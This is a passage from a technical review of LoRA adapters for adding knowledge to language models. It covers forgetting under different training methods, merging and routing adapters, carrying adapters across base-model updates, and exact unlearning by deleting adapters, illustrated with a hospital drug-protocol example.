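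Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it learns from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.1, and all wrong answers together 0.5. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.8 and 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution over correct answers is closer to the original, as measured by the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one. In this example, the distance is log 2, or about 0.69. Supervised training on examples that all contain the second answer would push that answer's probability towards 1 and the distance towards log 10, or about 2.30.

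A fact such as a drug's dose leaves training much less choice. If only one answer is correct and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, any training that succeeds must move the model a distance of about log 1,000, or 6.9, on that question. The methods can still differ in the wording around the dose and in their effects on other questions. Reinforcement learning also rarely stores a fact that the model can't already produce, as Tan and colleagues found. The link between distance and forgetting is therefore better established for new skills than for new facts.

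*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second difficulty by putting the answer in the prompt. It uses on-policy distillation, as in the twenty-fact test, but the teacher's prompt contains a worked example instead of a stated fact. On a tool-use dataset, the model solved 42% of the problems without an example and 100% with one. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (0.68 against 1.26, in the units used above), but the student may end up further away than the teacher.

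To test the learning of new facts, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Indirect test questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depend on the new facts without naming them.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the raw articles | 9% | 7% |
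| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

These scores measure how well the model learned the facts, not whether it kept them through later training. The retention test trained the model on three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost much of each skill when training moved on to the next.

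In the twenty-fact test by O'Neill and colleagues, however, on-policy distillation kept less than supervised training on varied examples did. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, because a weak model is a poor teacher. In a test on science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning at three billion parameters, but four points better at seven billion and seven points better at 14 billion. O'Neill and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter model. A hospital with a larger model might do better, but would have to test this on its own protocols. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long.

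### One adapter per domain

If each domain has its own adapter and the software activates only one at a time, training a new adapter can't change the answers of the old ones. But the software then has to pick the right adapter, which *METEORA* (Xu, Lai and Huang, 2025) identifies as an obstacle to putting many adapters in one model.

Back and colleagues first tested the case where the right adapter is always chosen. They divided a list of invented names and phone numbers, about 64,000 tokens long, into eight parts and trained a rank-4 adapter on each. They also trained one rank-32 adapter, which has as many parameters as the eight combined, on the whole list. The eight small adapters kept high accuracy, while the large one did not learn the list well.

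This may reflect more training per entry as well as more usable capacity. At roughly 25 tokens per entry, the list has about 2,560 entries. If every adapter was trained on 12,000 examples, as in the earlier phone-number tests, the large adapter was trained on each entry about five times, and each small adapter was trained on each of its own entries about 37 times.

A practical system has to choose an adapter from the question alone. Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each of the 15 papers in their PaperQA test, then used a standard text-matching model to select the adapter whose paper was most similar to the question. This performed worse than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers, because an adapter for the wrong paper had no training on the right one.

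They found the same problem within long documents. They cut each document into chunks, trained a rank-4 adapter on each chunk, and compared these adapters with one rank-16 adapter trained on the whole document. NarrativeQA has questions about long stories, and answers are scored by how much their wording overlaps with reference answers. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about articles, scored by accuracy.

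| Method | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 13.08 | 16.35 | 32.01 | 26.06 |
| One adapter for the document | 27.05 | 25.78 | 42.42 | 44.10 |
| Best-matching chunk adapter | 19.95 | 19.13 | 37.83 | 39.46 |
| Three best chunk adapters, merged | 22.42 | 21.15 | 42.42 | 46.26 |
| No adapter, document in the prompt | 33.81 | 35.22 | 70.20 | 72.89 |

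On NarrativeQA, the single adapter did better than the chunk adapters, even though they had more parameters in total. The stories were 10,000 to 20,000 tokens long and each chunk was about 2,000, so a story had five to ten adapters with a combined rank of 20 to 40. Many of the questions require information from several parts of the story, which no individual chunk adapter has. On QuALITY, where the evidence for an answer is more often in one place, three merged adapters did as well as or better than the single one.

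Three other ways of choosing an adapter, which match the question's tokens to the adapters' weights, didn't solve the problem. On NarrativeQA with Qwen3-8B, the four methods scored between 18.34 and 21.93 when they picked one adapter, below the single adapter's 25.78. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) propose choosing by a representation of the task instead, but they designed this approach for adapters that hold different tasks.

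Merging several likely adapters is a hedge against picking the wrong one, but the result depends on how the software combines them. Adding three adapters gives

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃

which is three times their average. In the experiments on PaperQA, this changed the base model so much that performance collapsed. Dividing the sum by three repaired most of the damage. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately did about as well, although it gives

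(B₁ + B₂ + B₃)(A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / 9

which includes six mismatched products such as B₁A₂.

TIES was the most reliable method. It discards the smallest weights in each adapter, chooses the dominant sign for each remaining position, and averages only the values with that sign. The merged adapters came close to the performance of the single adapter trained on all the papers. DARE, which drops weights at random and enlarges the rest, did worse, probably because it discards parts of the stored facts.

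Even TIES loses information when every merged adapter is relevant. Back and colleagues merged between one and five adapters, always the ones trained on the papers that the questions came from, so no selection errors were possible. Performance fell with each adapter they added. A plain average of N adapters shows why this can happen. For a question about the first paper, it contributes

(1/N)B₁A₁x + (1/N)(B₂A₂x + … + B_N A_N x)

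so the useful term shrinks as N grows, and the other terms add changes learned from unrelated papers. TIES reduces these conflicts but does not remove them.

Putting the document in the prompt scored higher than any adapter used alone in these tests. Adding three merged chunk adapters to the prompted document raised the score further in three of the four comparisons, reaching 76.26 on QuALITY with Qwen3-8B, but slightly lowered Llama's score on QuALITY. A hospital that still has its protocols as text could therefore use adapters alongside the documents.

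Separate adapters work best when the choice of adapter doesn't depend on the question. The software in an eye clinic, for example, can always load the eye adapter. Choosing by similarity is likely to fail when one adapter holds last year's protocol for a drug and another holds this year's, because the two texts are nearly identical. The hospital would therefore have to withdraw the old adapter when it adds the new one. A question about a patient who needs both an eye drug and a heart drug may require two adapters at once, which brings back the interference that separating them was meant to avoid.

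## What happens to an adapter when its base model is updated?

Training fits an adapter to one base model, so updating that model can disable the adapter even though the adapter's own weights stay the same. After the update, the adapter receives different vectors, and later layers may process its output differently.

Suppose a rank-1 adapter has A = [1, 0] and B = (0, 2), and the base model represents a question about a drug's dose as x = (1, 0). Then Ax = 1, and the adapter adds BAx = (0, 2), which pushes the model towards the right dose. If the updated base model represents the same question as (0, 1), then Ax = 0 and the adapter adds nothing. To users, the model seems to have forgotten the dose, although the adapter's weights have not changed.

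A smaller change in the base model does less damage. If the update turns the vector by 30 degrees, to (0.87, 0.5), the adapter adds (0, 1.73), which is 87% of its old contribution. An update can also make the adapter act on the wrong questions. If (1, 0) now represents a question about another drug, the adapter pushes the answer to that question towards the first drug's dose.

### Refreshes and new generations

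Some updates keep the model's architecture and vocabulary and change only the weights, through further training. Chen and colleagues call this a refresh. A new generation of a model may also have different layers and a different vocabulary. Their study of personal adapters on phones included both kinds of update:

| Base model | Layers | Layers with standard attention | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
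| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 36 | 151,936 |
| Its refresh, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 | 36 | 151,936 |
| Its next generation, Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 8 | 248,320 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32 | 32 | 32,064 |
| Its next generation, Phi-4-mini | 32 | 32 | 200,064 |

After a refresh, every matrix in the old adapter still fits a matrix in the base model, so the adapter loads without an error. An adapter for Qwen3-4B doesn't fit Qwen3.5-4B, because three-quarters of the new model's layers use another type of attention with different matrices.

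The two Phi models have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length, but they organise attention differently, so only some of the matrices match in shape, and even those may serve different functions. When Chen and colleagues copied just the parts of the old adapters that matched in shape, only 107 of 2,555 answers changed and accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points.

### Using the old adapter unchanged

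The easiest way to handle an update is to add the old adapter to the new weights. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *PortLLM* that this is usually enough. They trained rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B for seven standard tasks. They then simulated an update by training the base model further on OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions with answers, and added the old adapters to the updated model. The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks.

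| Task | Updated model alone | With the old adapter | With a new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 87.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 75.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 75.1% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 15.2% | 41.3% | 35.0% |

On six of the seven tasks, the old adapters scored within about one point of new ones. On the seventh, GSM8K, the old adapter scored 6.4 points higher, which may mean the new one was poorly tuned. The old adapters worked about as well when the simulated update changed all the base model's weights.

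Khan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which is much weaker than these scores. They write the model with a new adapter as

W′ + BA_new = (W′ + BA_old) + (BA_new − BA_old)

and show that the last term is 79 to 194 times smaller than the rest, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. But any adapter is small compared with W′. The same argument would justify using no adapter at all, since the neglected term would then be BA_new, which is also small. Yet leaving out the adapter costs about 15 points on RTE. The relevant comparison is between the last term and the adapter itself.

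Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) obtained less favourable results in *ReLoRA*. They trained an adapter for MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B, then continued pretraining the base model on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, one after another. After each round, they reattached the old adapter. It always scored lower than it had on the original model, but higher than the updated model did without an adapter.

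The old adapter worked best with the last of the four updated models, which had been through all four rounds of further training, so more training did not always lead to a greater loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that this was because the news articles in the last round resembled Llama's original training data.

The model without an adapter was easy to beat in this test. In the paper's main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 26.2% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model knows far more than this score reflects, so it probably failed to answer in the expected form. An old adapter could have done better just by preserving the form of the answers, even if it had lost some of its knowledge.

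Khan et al. and Xu et al. made their own base-model updates. Chen et al. used a real release, moving personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to its updated version. The adapters predicted which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film. The comparison includes a general tagging adapter trained on films tagged by other people, like one a phone maker could supply with the new model.

| Model | Accuracy | Previously right answers now wrong |
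|---|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 58.9% | – |
| Refreshed base, same personal adapter | 51.6% | 23% |
| Refreshed base, general tagging adapter | 44.5% | 37% |
| Refreshed base, personal adapter retrained from the person's tags | 58.3% | 17% |

The 7.2-point average loss is the net result of larger changes in individual answers. The copied adapter lost 23% of the right answers, or about 13.5 points, so it must also have corrected earlier mistakes worth about 6 points. It did worse for 18 of the 19 people but kept about half of the old model's advantage over the general adapter.

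These results are compatible because the updates differed. The Qwen refresh altered both the model's weights and how it encodes word positions, and was probably a larger change than a short extra round of training on OpenOrca. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) also report in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that old adapters often do substantially worse on newer versions of a model. Their method and the one proposed in *CAR-LoRA* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) both change the adapter's initial training to make it more tolerant of later updates, so neither can help a hospital whose adapter already exists.

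A hospital can test an old adapter on an updated model in minutes, and should check the results question by question. It should also test general medicine, because Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage.

### Training further from the old adapter

If the old adapter still partly works, it may be a better starting point for retraining than a new one. The ReLoRA method of Xu and colleagues needs the old adapter, both versions of the base model and labelled training data. It starts from the weighted sum

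α · Π(W′ − W) + β · BA

where W′ − W is the change in the base model, and Π compresses that change to the rank of an adapter. The method chooses the weights α and β by trying 20 pairs on 512 held-out examples. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next pair. A full grid with ten values for each weight would take 100 trials.

The best β was between 1.4 and 1.9 in every case, so the method strengthens the old adapter. In the toy case, multiplying the adapter by 1.15 restores its full contribution when the update turns the question's vector by 30 degrees, but no value of β makes any difference when the vector turns by 90 degrees.

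The best α was between 0.1 and 0.7. This result is harder to interpret, because W′ already contains the whole update and a positive α adds part of it again. Xu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the update contains knowledge useful for the task.

Training then minimises

loss on the task + (λ/2)(‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖²)

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices. At first λ is 0.001, which holds the adapter near its starting point. It later falls to 0.0001, so that the adapter can move further if the data require it.

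Xu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B after further training on OpenOrca. The table gives the average accuracy and total time for six tasks.

| Starting point | Average accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter | 88.8% | 12,628 minutes |
| Old adapter, ordinary training | 89.2% | 6,671 minutes |
| ReLoRA | 89.9% | 5,437 minutes |

Most of the time saved comes from starting with the old adapter. Ordinary training from that starting point saves 5,957 minutes, and the rest of the method saves another 1,234.

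The paper's headline speed-up of 8.9 times is for a single task and counts only the time to reach a chosen accuracy. Over the six complete runs, the speed-up was 2.3 times. The two measurements are also hard to reconcile. On the task with the 8.9-fold gain, a new adapter reportedly took 4,255 minutes to reach the target accuracy but only 2,791 minutes for the entire process.

Another comparison in the paper makes direct reuse look worse than it is. Using the old adapter unchanged corresponds to α = 0 and β = 1, but Xu and colleagues present α = β = 1 as the naive approach. Setting α to 1 adds the whole update a second time. Accuracy on sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics was 35.6% with α = β = 1, compared with 77.2% for the best weights.

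Chen and colleagues found that, after the Qwen refresh, retraining from the old adapter gave accuracy 1.0 point lower than retraining from the general tagging adapter. This is a harder comparison than starting from scratch, because the general adapter had already learned the task on the refreshed model. An old adapter therefore seems most useful as a starting point when nobody has trained a related one for the new version.

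### Translating the weights

A new generation calls for something more ambitious. If a matrix M turned every old input vector into the matching new one, and a matrix N did the same for the outputs, the right adapter for the new model would be

N B A M⁻¹

In the toy case, M swaps the two coordinates and N changes nothing. AM⁻¹ is then [0, 1], which gives 1 for the vector (0, 1), as the old A did for (1, 0). Real models are never related this exactly, so any translation is an approximation.

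*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses only the weights. It takes the strongest singular vectors of the new matrix W′, collects them in U and V, and replaces the adapter with

U Uᵀ B A V Vᵀ

This projection keeps the part of the adapter that lies along the new matrix's main directions and drops the rest. It doesn't rotate the adapter, so in the toy case, if W′ uses both coordinates, the adapter is unchanged and still adds nothing. The method therefore depends on the two models already using similar directions, and it skips layers where they don't. ProLoRA, a follow-up by the same group, also transfers the part of the adapter outside the main directions.

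The results for both methods come from image generators. They show that these adapters can sometimes transfer to another base model without new training data, but provide little evidence about whether facts added to a language model would transfer too.

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models of different sizes. It finds the main singular vectors of both base models and computes the least-squares linear transformation from the old set to the new one. It then applies this transformation to the adapter's update, without using any training data. The method's weak point is its assumption that matching directions in the weights also represent the same content.

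Researchers disagree about how well translation works. *LoRASuite* (2025) estimates the transformation between the two models from their weights, including the vectors of words in both vocabularies. It then pairs the most similar layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer), translates the adapter pair by pair, and trains it briefly on about 100 examples. On MiniCPM, a small language model, translation alone improved results very little, but after the brief training the adapter beat one retrained on the full data.

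Chen and colleagues tried the method on the step from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini and got the opposite result.

| Phi-4-mini with | Accuracy on film tags |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 26.3% |
| Translated adapter | 8.9% |
| Translated adapter, trained on up to 100 labelled films | 26.2% |
| New adapter, same training | 47.6% |
| General tagging adapter, same training | 57.7% |

Chen and colleagues traced most of the failure to the published formula, which uses the transposes of certain weight matrices where an exact translation requires their inverses. If the old and new models are identical, translation should leave the adapter's update BA unchanged, but for an attention matrix W the formula gives BA·WᵀW. When they translated one person's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to the same Phi-3.5-mini, some of its updates grew by a factor of 5 to 61, and accuracy fell by 25.8 points. After they replaced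 the transposes with approximate inverses and left the feed-forward updates untransformed, only one answer changed.

These results are inconclusive because Chen and colleagues tested their own version of LoRASuite, a competing method. They wrote it from the equations because the released code doesn't support the Phi models. They also report results with the corrected formula only for the test with identical models, so LoRASuite might have done better on the actual upgrade with that correction.

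But another of their measurements suggests a limit for any linear translation. The best linear map between the two models' vectors for the same 28,701 tokens left a relative error of 48.8%. Even in the favourable MiniCPM result, nearly all the gain appeared after training on examples. For now, a translated adapter is at most a starting point for training, and it could be worse than a new adapter.

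### Retraining from kept data

A hospital that still has its training data can train a new adapter on the new base model. This works however the layers or vocabulary have changed, and it doesn't carry over errors from the old adapter. But getting the data is often difficult. The LoRA-X paper notes that privacy or licensing may make the original data unavailable, and that synthetic data may not represent it well.

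Retraining an adapter on a new base model can require new training settings as well as the original data, because the best settings can change with the base model. When Chen and colleagues retrained their film-tag adapters on three new-generation models with the original settings, accuracy ended 2.3, 5.1 and 2.7 points below its level before the upgrade. With settings chosen on held-out data, it ended 2.4, 2.3 and 0.1 points above that level. All three chosen learning rates were lower than the original.

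Retraining can also restore the average score while changing many individual answers. In *MUSCLE*, an Apple study, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained adapters with the same data and procedure on successive base models and counted negative flips. The table shows their results for the update from Llama 1 7B to Llama 2 7B.

| Test | Accuracy, Llama 1 | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Negative flips, share of all items | Share of Llama 1's right answers |
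|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% | 15% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |

On GSM8K the new model was clearly better, yet it missed about a third of the problems the old one had solved. Some of these new errors would probably occur even if the adapter were retrained on the old base model. Chen and colleagues found that two retraining runs with identical settings differed by two to three points in accuracy, on average, for the same person's data. Comparing two runs on the old base model would show how many of the new errors come from the update. The cause hardly matters to a hospital, since staff who have learned to trust certain answers will meet new errors either way.

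To reduce the flips, Echterhoff and colleagues train the new adapter a second time on the same data, with both the old and the new fine-tuned models as teachers. At each token, they check whether the adapter being trained predicts the correct token. If it does, training moves its probabilities towards those of the new model; otherwise, training moves them towards those of the old model, which may have predicted the token correctly.

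For the Llama update, this cut the flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of all items on HellaSwag and from 11.6% to 7.6% on PIQA, but only from 8.5% to 7.6% on GSM8K. Accuracy on HellaSwag also rose to 79.5%, so part of the reduction there comes from the model making fewer errors overall. But flips on HellaSwag fell by 41% while total errors fell by about 24%, so the method protected old answers in particular.

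The benefit was largest when the two models were about equally accurate. In the update from Phi 1.5 to the much better Phi 2, flips on HellaSwag rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. The method compares probabilities token by token, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not study updates that change the vocabulary.

### Learning from the old model

A phone that has deleted a person's film tags can't retrain an adapter on them, but until the upgrade is complete it still has a model that learned from them. The Heirloom system of Chen and colleagues uses that model as a teacher. It needs the old base model, the old adapter and a set of questions, but no answers. The procedure has four steps:

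1. The old model with the personal adapter answers the questions, and the phone stores its probabilities for the possible answers.
2. The phone removes the old base model from memory and loads the new one. It never has to hold both at once.
3. A new adapter, which starts from a general one for the same task, learns to give the same probabilities.
4. The phone replaces the old adapter and deletes the stored probabilities.

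Comparing answers rather than tokens gets around the change of vocabulary. For each of the 15 tags, the teacher's score z is its score for the tag's first token, and the probability of a tag is

p(tag) = exp(z_tag) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₅))

The new model computes the same 15 probabilities with its own tokens, and training minimises the KL divergence between the two sets. If the old model gives a film 60% for "dark comedy" and 40% for "violence", the new one learns to match both probabilities. Training on only the old model's top choice lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

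The table shows accuracy on new films after each of the three upgrades.

| Adapter on the new base model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Old model before the upgrade) | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| General tagging adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Learned from the old model, invented films | 53.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| Learned from the old model, other people's films | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
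| Learned from the old model, the person's own films | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Retrained from the person's own tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

The new adapter, given descriptions of up to 128 of the person's films but none of the tags, matched the old adapter's accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining. When Chen and colleagues used the old base model with only a general adapter as the teacher, accuracy was about 43% to 44%. The personal adapter must therefore have supplied most of what the new one learned.

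On the refresh, the method reached 58.1%, versus 51.6% for the copied adapter. Starting the method from the copied adapter instead of the general one lowered its result by 5.1 points. After this update, the old model's answers transferred its knowledge much better than its weights did.

The new adapter also changed fewer correct answers than retraining did on two of the three upgrades (14% versus 21%, and 13% versus 17%), and about as many on the third. But it copies the teacher's mistakes too, and retraining corrected more of them, so the new adapter is a reasonable choice for tagging films but a poor one for drug doses.

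How much the new adapter learns from the old model depends on the questions used to train it. In a test on predicting the star ratings that 100 people gave in their product reviews, the old model scored 73.8%. A new adapter trained on the old model's outputs scored 72.9% with 128 reviews per person and 74.5% with all 450. An adapter retrained on the real ratings for all 450 reviews scored 75.1%.

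Free text is harder to carry over. Writing news headlines in a person's style had no fixed set of answers, so the new model trained on headlines that the old one wrote. The scores below measure overlap with the person's real headlines.

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model before the upgrade | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| New model, general headline adapter | 11.1 | 12.1 |
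| New model, learned from the old one | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| New model, retrained on real headlines | 13.1 | 14.6 |

Learning from the old model roughly preserved its performance, while retraining on the real headlines improved on it. Some of the difference is due to the amount of data, since retraining used each person's whole history of 510 to 1,000 articles and learning from the old model used at most 512.

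None of these tasks tests facts. As with replay, a sample of questions that is enough for habits won't cover every dose, so a hospital using this method for its protocols would have to ask the old model about each dose it wanted to keep and check the answers. If it still has the protocols as text, retraining from them is safer. The method is more useful to an organisation that has lost its training data but can still list the questions that matter, provided it starts before deleting the old base model. The new adapter is also another copy of what the old one learned, which matters if someone later asks for that knowledge to be deleted.

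Moving an adapter to a new base model requires modest computing power. On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving one film-tag adapter from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

### Apple's on-device adapters

Apple let app developers add their own LoRA adapters to the on-device language model in its operating systems. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so a developer needed a separate adapter for every version. According to Chen and colleagues, the model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. A developer who had kept the training data could retrain the adapter for each new version. An adapter trained on a user's private data is harder to replace, because the developer can't retrain it on a server without collecting that data.

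In a forum thread, a developer asked whether Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the software for training these adapters, would have a version for OS 27. The toolkit's page still listed 26.0.0 as the latest version. The reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", with a promise to update the page.

Keeping the training data doesn't help here, because the new system has no supported way to load an adapter. Developers who relied on adapters will presumably have to put the knowledge into the prompt or run their own model. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid this problem by keeping the old base model and the adapter, but it then misses the improvements in newer versions.

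## Does deleting an adapter delete the knowledge?

Suppose a hospital added a drug handbook to its model through an adapter, and has to remove it after the publisher wins a licensing dispute. If the adapter is a separate file, the hospital can delete it in seconds. But the handbook's contents may remain anywhere else they were copied before the deletion, and the base model may already have contained some of them.

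### A separate adapter

After the deletion, each adapted layer computes Wx again instead of Wx + BAx. Training never changed W, so the remaining weights are exactly what they would have been if the hospital had never used the handbook.

If the handbook was the adapter's only training material, deleting the adapter is exact unlearning, because a model retrained without the handbook is the base model. The hospital can confirm this by comparing the weight files, without testing any answers.

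Deleting the file also removes everything else the adapter held. To remove one handbook from an adapter trained on fifty, the hospital needs to train a new adapter on the other forty-nine. The new adapter has to start from scratch, with B at zero, because the old adapter's weights depend on the deleted handbook. The hospital must also discard any summaries or question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from that handbook, because they contain the same facts.

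### A merged adapter

If the hospital still has W or can download it again, it can delete the merged matrix W′, and the removal is as exact as with a separate adapter. Otherwise it can subtract BA from W′. For the subtraction, it needs the adapter exactly as it was when merged, including its scaling constant, so it can't delete the adapter file until it has finished.

Rounding can also leave small errors. Suppose the software stores three significant digits of each weight:

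| Original weight | Adapter's change | Stored after merging | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0512 | 0.00134 | 0.0525 | 0.0512 |
| 0.0998 | 0.00130 | 0.101 | 0.0997 |

Subtraction recovers the first weight but not the second. Merging moved the second past 0.1, where neighbouring three-digit numbers are ten times further apart, so it lost a digit. The same thing happens when computers round in binary. These errors are too small to hold a usable fact in any obvious way, but they depend on BA, so the result is no longer exactly the base model. If the hospital quantized the model after merging, the rounding steps may be larger than the adapter's changes, and subtraction could move some weights further from their original values.

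Subtraction fails more seriously if someone has trained the merged model further. The earlier single-matrix example shows why. Let the two outputs again be scores for "5 mg" and "10 mg", and let W return zero for both drugs. The adapter stores the answer (1, 0) for drug A. Drug B's key overlaps drug A's by 0.3, so the merged matrix returns (0.3, 0) for drug B. Later training has to produce (0, 1) for drug B, so it adds the correction (−0.3, 1).

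If the hospital now subtracts the adapter, drug B's scores become (−0.3, 1). A model that had never learned about drug A would have given (0, 1). The −0.3 is a trace of the deleted fact, since it reveals that the earlier model favoured 5 mg for a similar question. In general, for a new question with the unit key k,

remaining update = update without the adapter − BAkkᵀ

Such a trace would be hard to read in a real network, but subtracting BA doesn't remove it. If the later training used text the merged model wrote, the deleted facts themselves may have entered the new weights. The reliable remedy is to return to W and repeat the later training without the adapter, provided the hospital kept the data and leaves out any such text.

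### Retraining less after each deletion

An organisation that receives many deletion requests may not want to retrain a whole adapter each time. SISA, the sharding method from *Machine Unlearning* (2019), limits the retraining further by training each shard's model on one slice of data after another and saving a copy after each slice. To delete a record from slice 4, the owner returns to the copy saved after slice 3 and retrains from there without the record. If the record is in slice 1, the owner has to retrain that shard's model from the start, because every saved copy was trained on the record.

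Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, adapt this idea to LoRA. Their method, S3T, assigns a group of the network's layers to each slice. With five slices, it works as follows:

1. Train the LoRA matrices in the top group of layers on slice 1, with no LoRA matrices active elsewhere.
2. Freeze them, and train those in the next group down on slices 1 and 2.
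3. Continue down the network, adding one slice at each stage, until the lowest group has trained on all five.

If a record in slice 3 must be deleted, the owner switches off the LoRA matrices in groups 3, 4 and 5. Groups 1 and 2 finished training before slice 3 was introduced, so no active part of the model depends on the record. This needs no retraining, but deleting one record removes what the model learned from three slices.

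To limit the loss, S3T trains several versions of the adapter with the slices in rotated orders. The table gives an example with four slices and shows which slices each version can still use after two deletions.

| Training order | After a deletion from slice 1 | After another from slice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

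The system first switches to the version with slices 2, 3 and 4, and then to the one with slices 3 and 4. It needs full retraining only when every version in every shard has lost its first slice. With m shards, L slices per shard and B rotated orders (at most L), and with deletions spread evenly over the data, the expected number of requests before that happens is about

mL × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(mB))

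For five shards of six slices each, this gives about 69 requests with one order and 120 with six. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured 66 and 124 on an image model. These numbers somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the system counts as working until its last shard fails, and by then it may be using only a single slice.

Each additional order added a modest 0.21 gigabytes of adapters across the five shards, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for the image model. Training takes more computation because every order needs its own run. With four slices, one run passes through 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 slices of data instead of four, although each stage trains only a quarter of the adapter. But handling 1,000 deletion requests on a set of small images was 2.8 times as fast as with SISA, and 25 times as fast as retraining after every request.

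Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared S3T, using four slices, with ordinary training of language models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers.

| Model | MMLU: untuned | MMLU: ordinary | MMLU: S3T | TruthfulQA: untuned | TruthfulQA: ordinary | TruthfulQA: S3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.6% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.5% | 51.8% | 51.6% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 39.6% |
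| Llama-3-8B | 62.2% | 59.2% | 59.6% | 43.9% | 46.6% | 48.5% |

S3T did about as well as ordinary training on most tests. But neither kind of training changed the MMLU scores by more than about three points, so this comparison can't show whether S3T teaches new facts as well as ordinary training does. Switching off slices barely changed most of the scores, but this means little for the same reason. If each slice held different protocols, the hospital would lose the protocols in every slice it switched off.

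The number of slices is also limited. On one text classification task, giving each slice a single layer worked poorly, and using too many slices reduced accuracy. A hospital with a small adapter and a few requests a year would do better to retrain the adapter. S3T makes more sense where requests arrive constantly and the service can't pause.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Deleting an adapter restores the base model, including any knowledge of the subject it already had. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained base models on general text that excluded four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each subject on the frozen base. When every text carried the right label, switching off an adapter left the model with about as little knowledge of that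 subject as a model trained on data that excluded it.

They then removed half of the labels, so unlabelled virology papers went into the base model's training like any other text. With all the adapters switched off, the compute ratio for the four subjects was 0.85, meaning that the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model trained on everything did after 85% of its training. Deleting the adapters had removed only a small part of what the model could do.

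A hospital that downloads an open model usually can't check how much medicine the pretraining data contained. But it can try its test questions on the base model before training the adapter. If the base model already answers a question correctly, it will probably still do so after the adapter is deleted.

Other adapters may also have been trained on the deleted data. The hospital might have used the same drug handbook to train both the eye clinic's adapter and the heart clinic's, or a passage might appear in two slices. SISA and S3T guarantee removal only if the owner can find every copy, so the hospital needs a record of which documents it used to train each adapter.

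A later adapter trained on top of the deleted one causes the same problem as training after a merge. If the first adapter was active while the second learned about drug B, the second learned the correction (−0.3, 1), and the −0.3 remains after the first is deleted. S3T switches off all later layers partly for this reason. To remove the first adapter's influence completely, the hospital would have to delete both and retrain the second on the base model alone.

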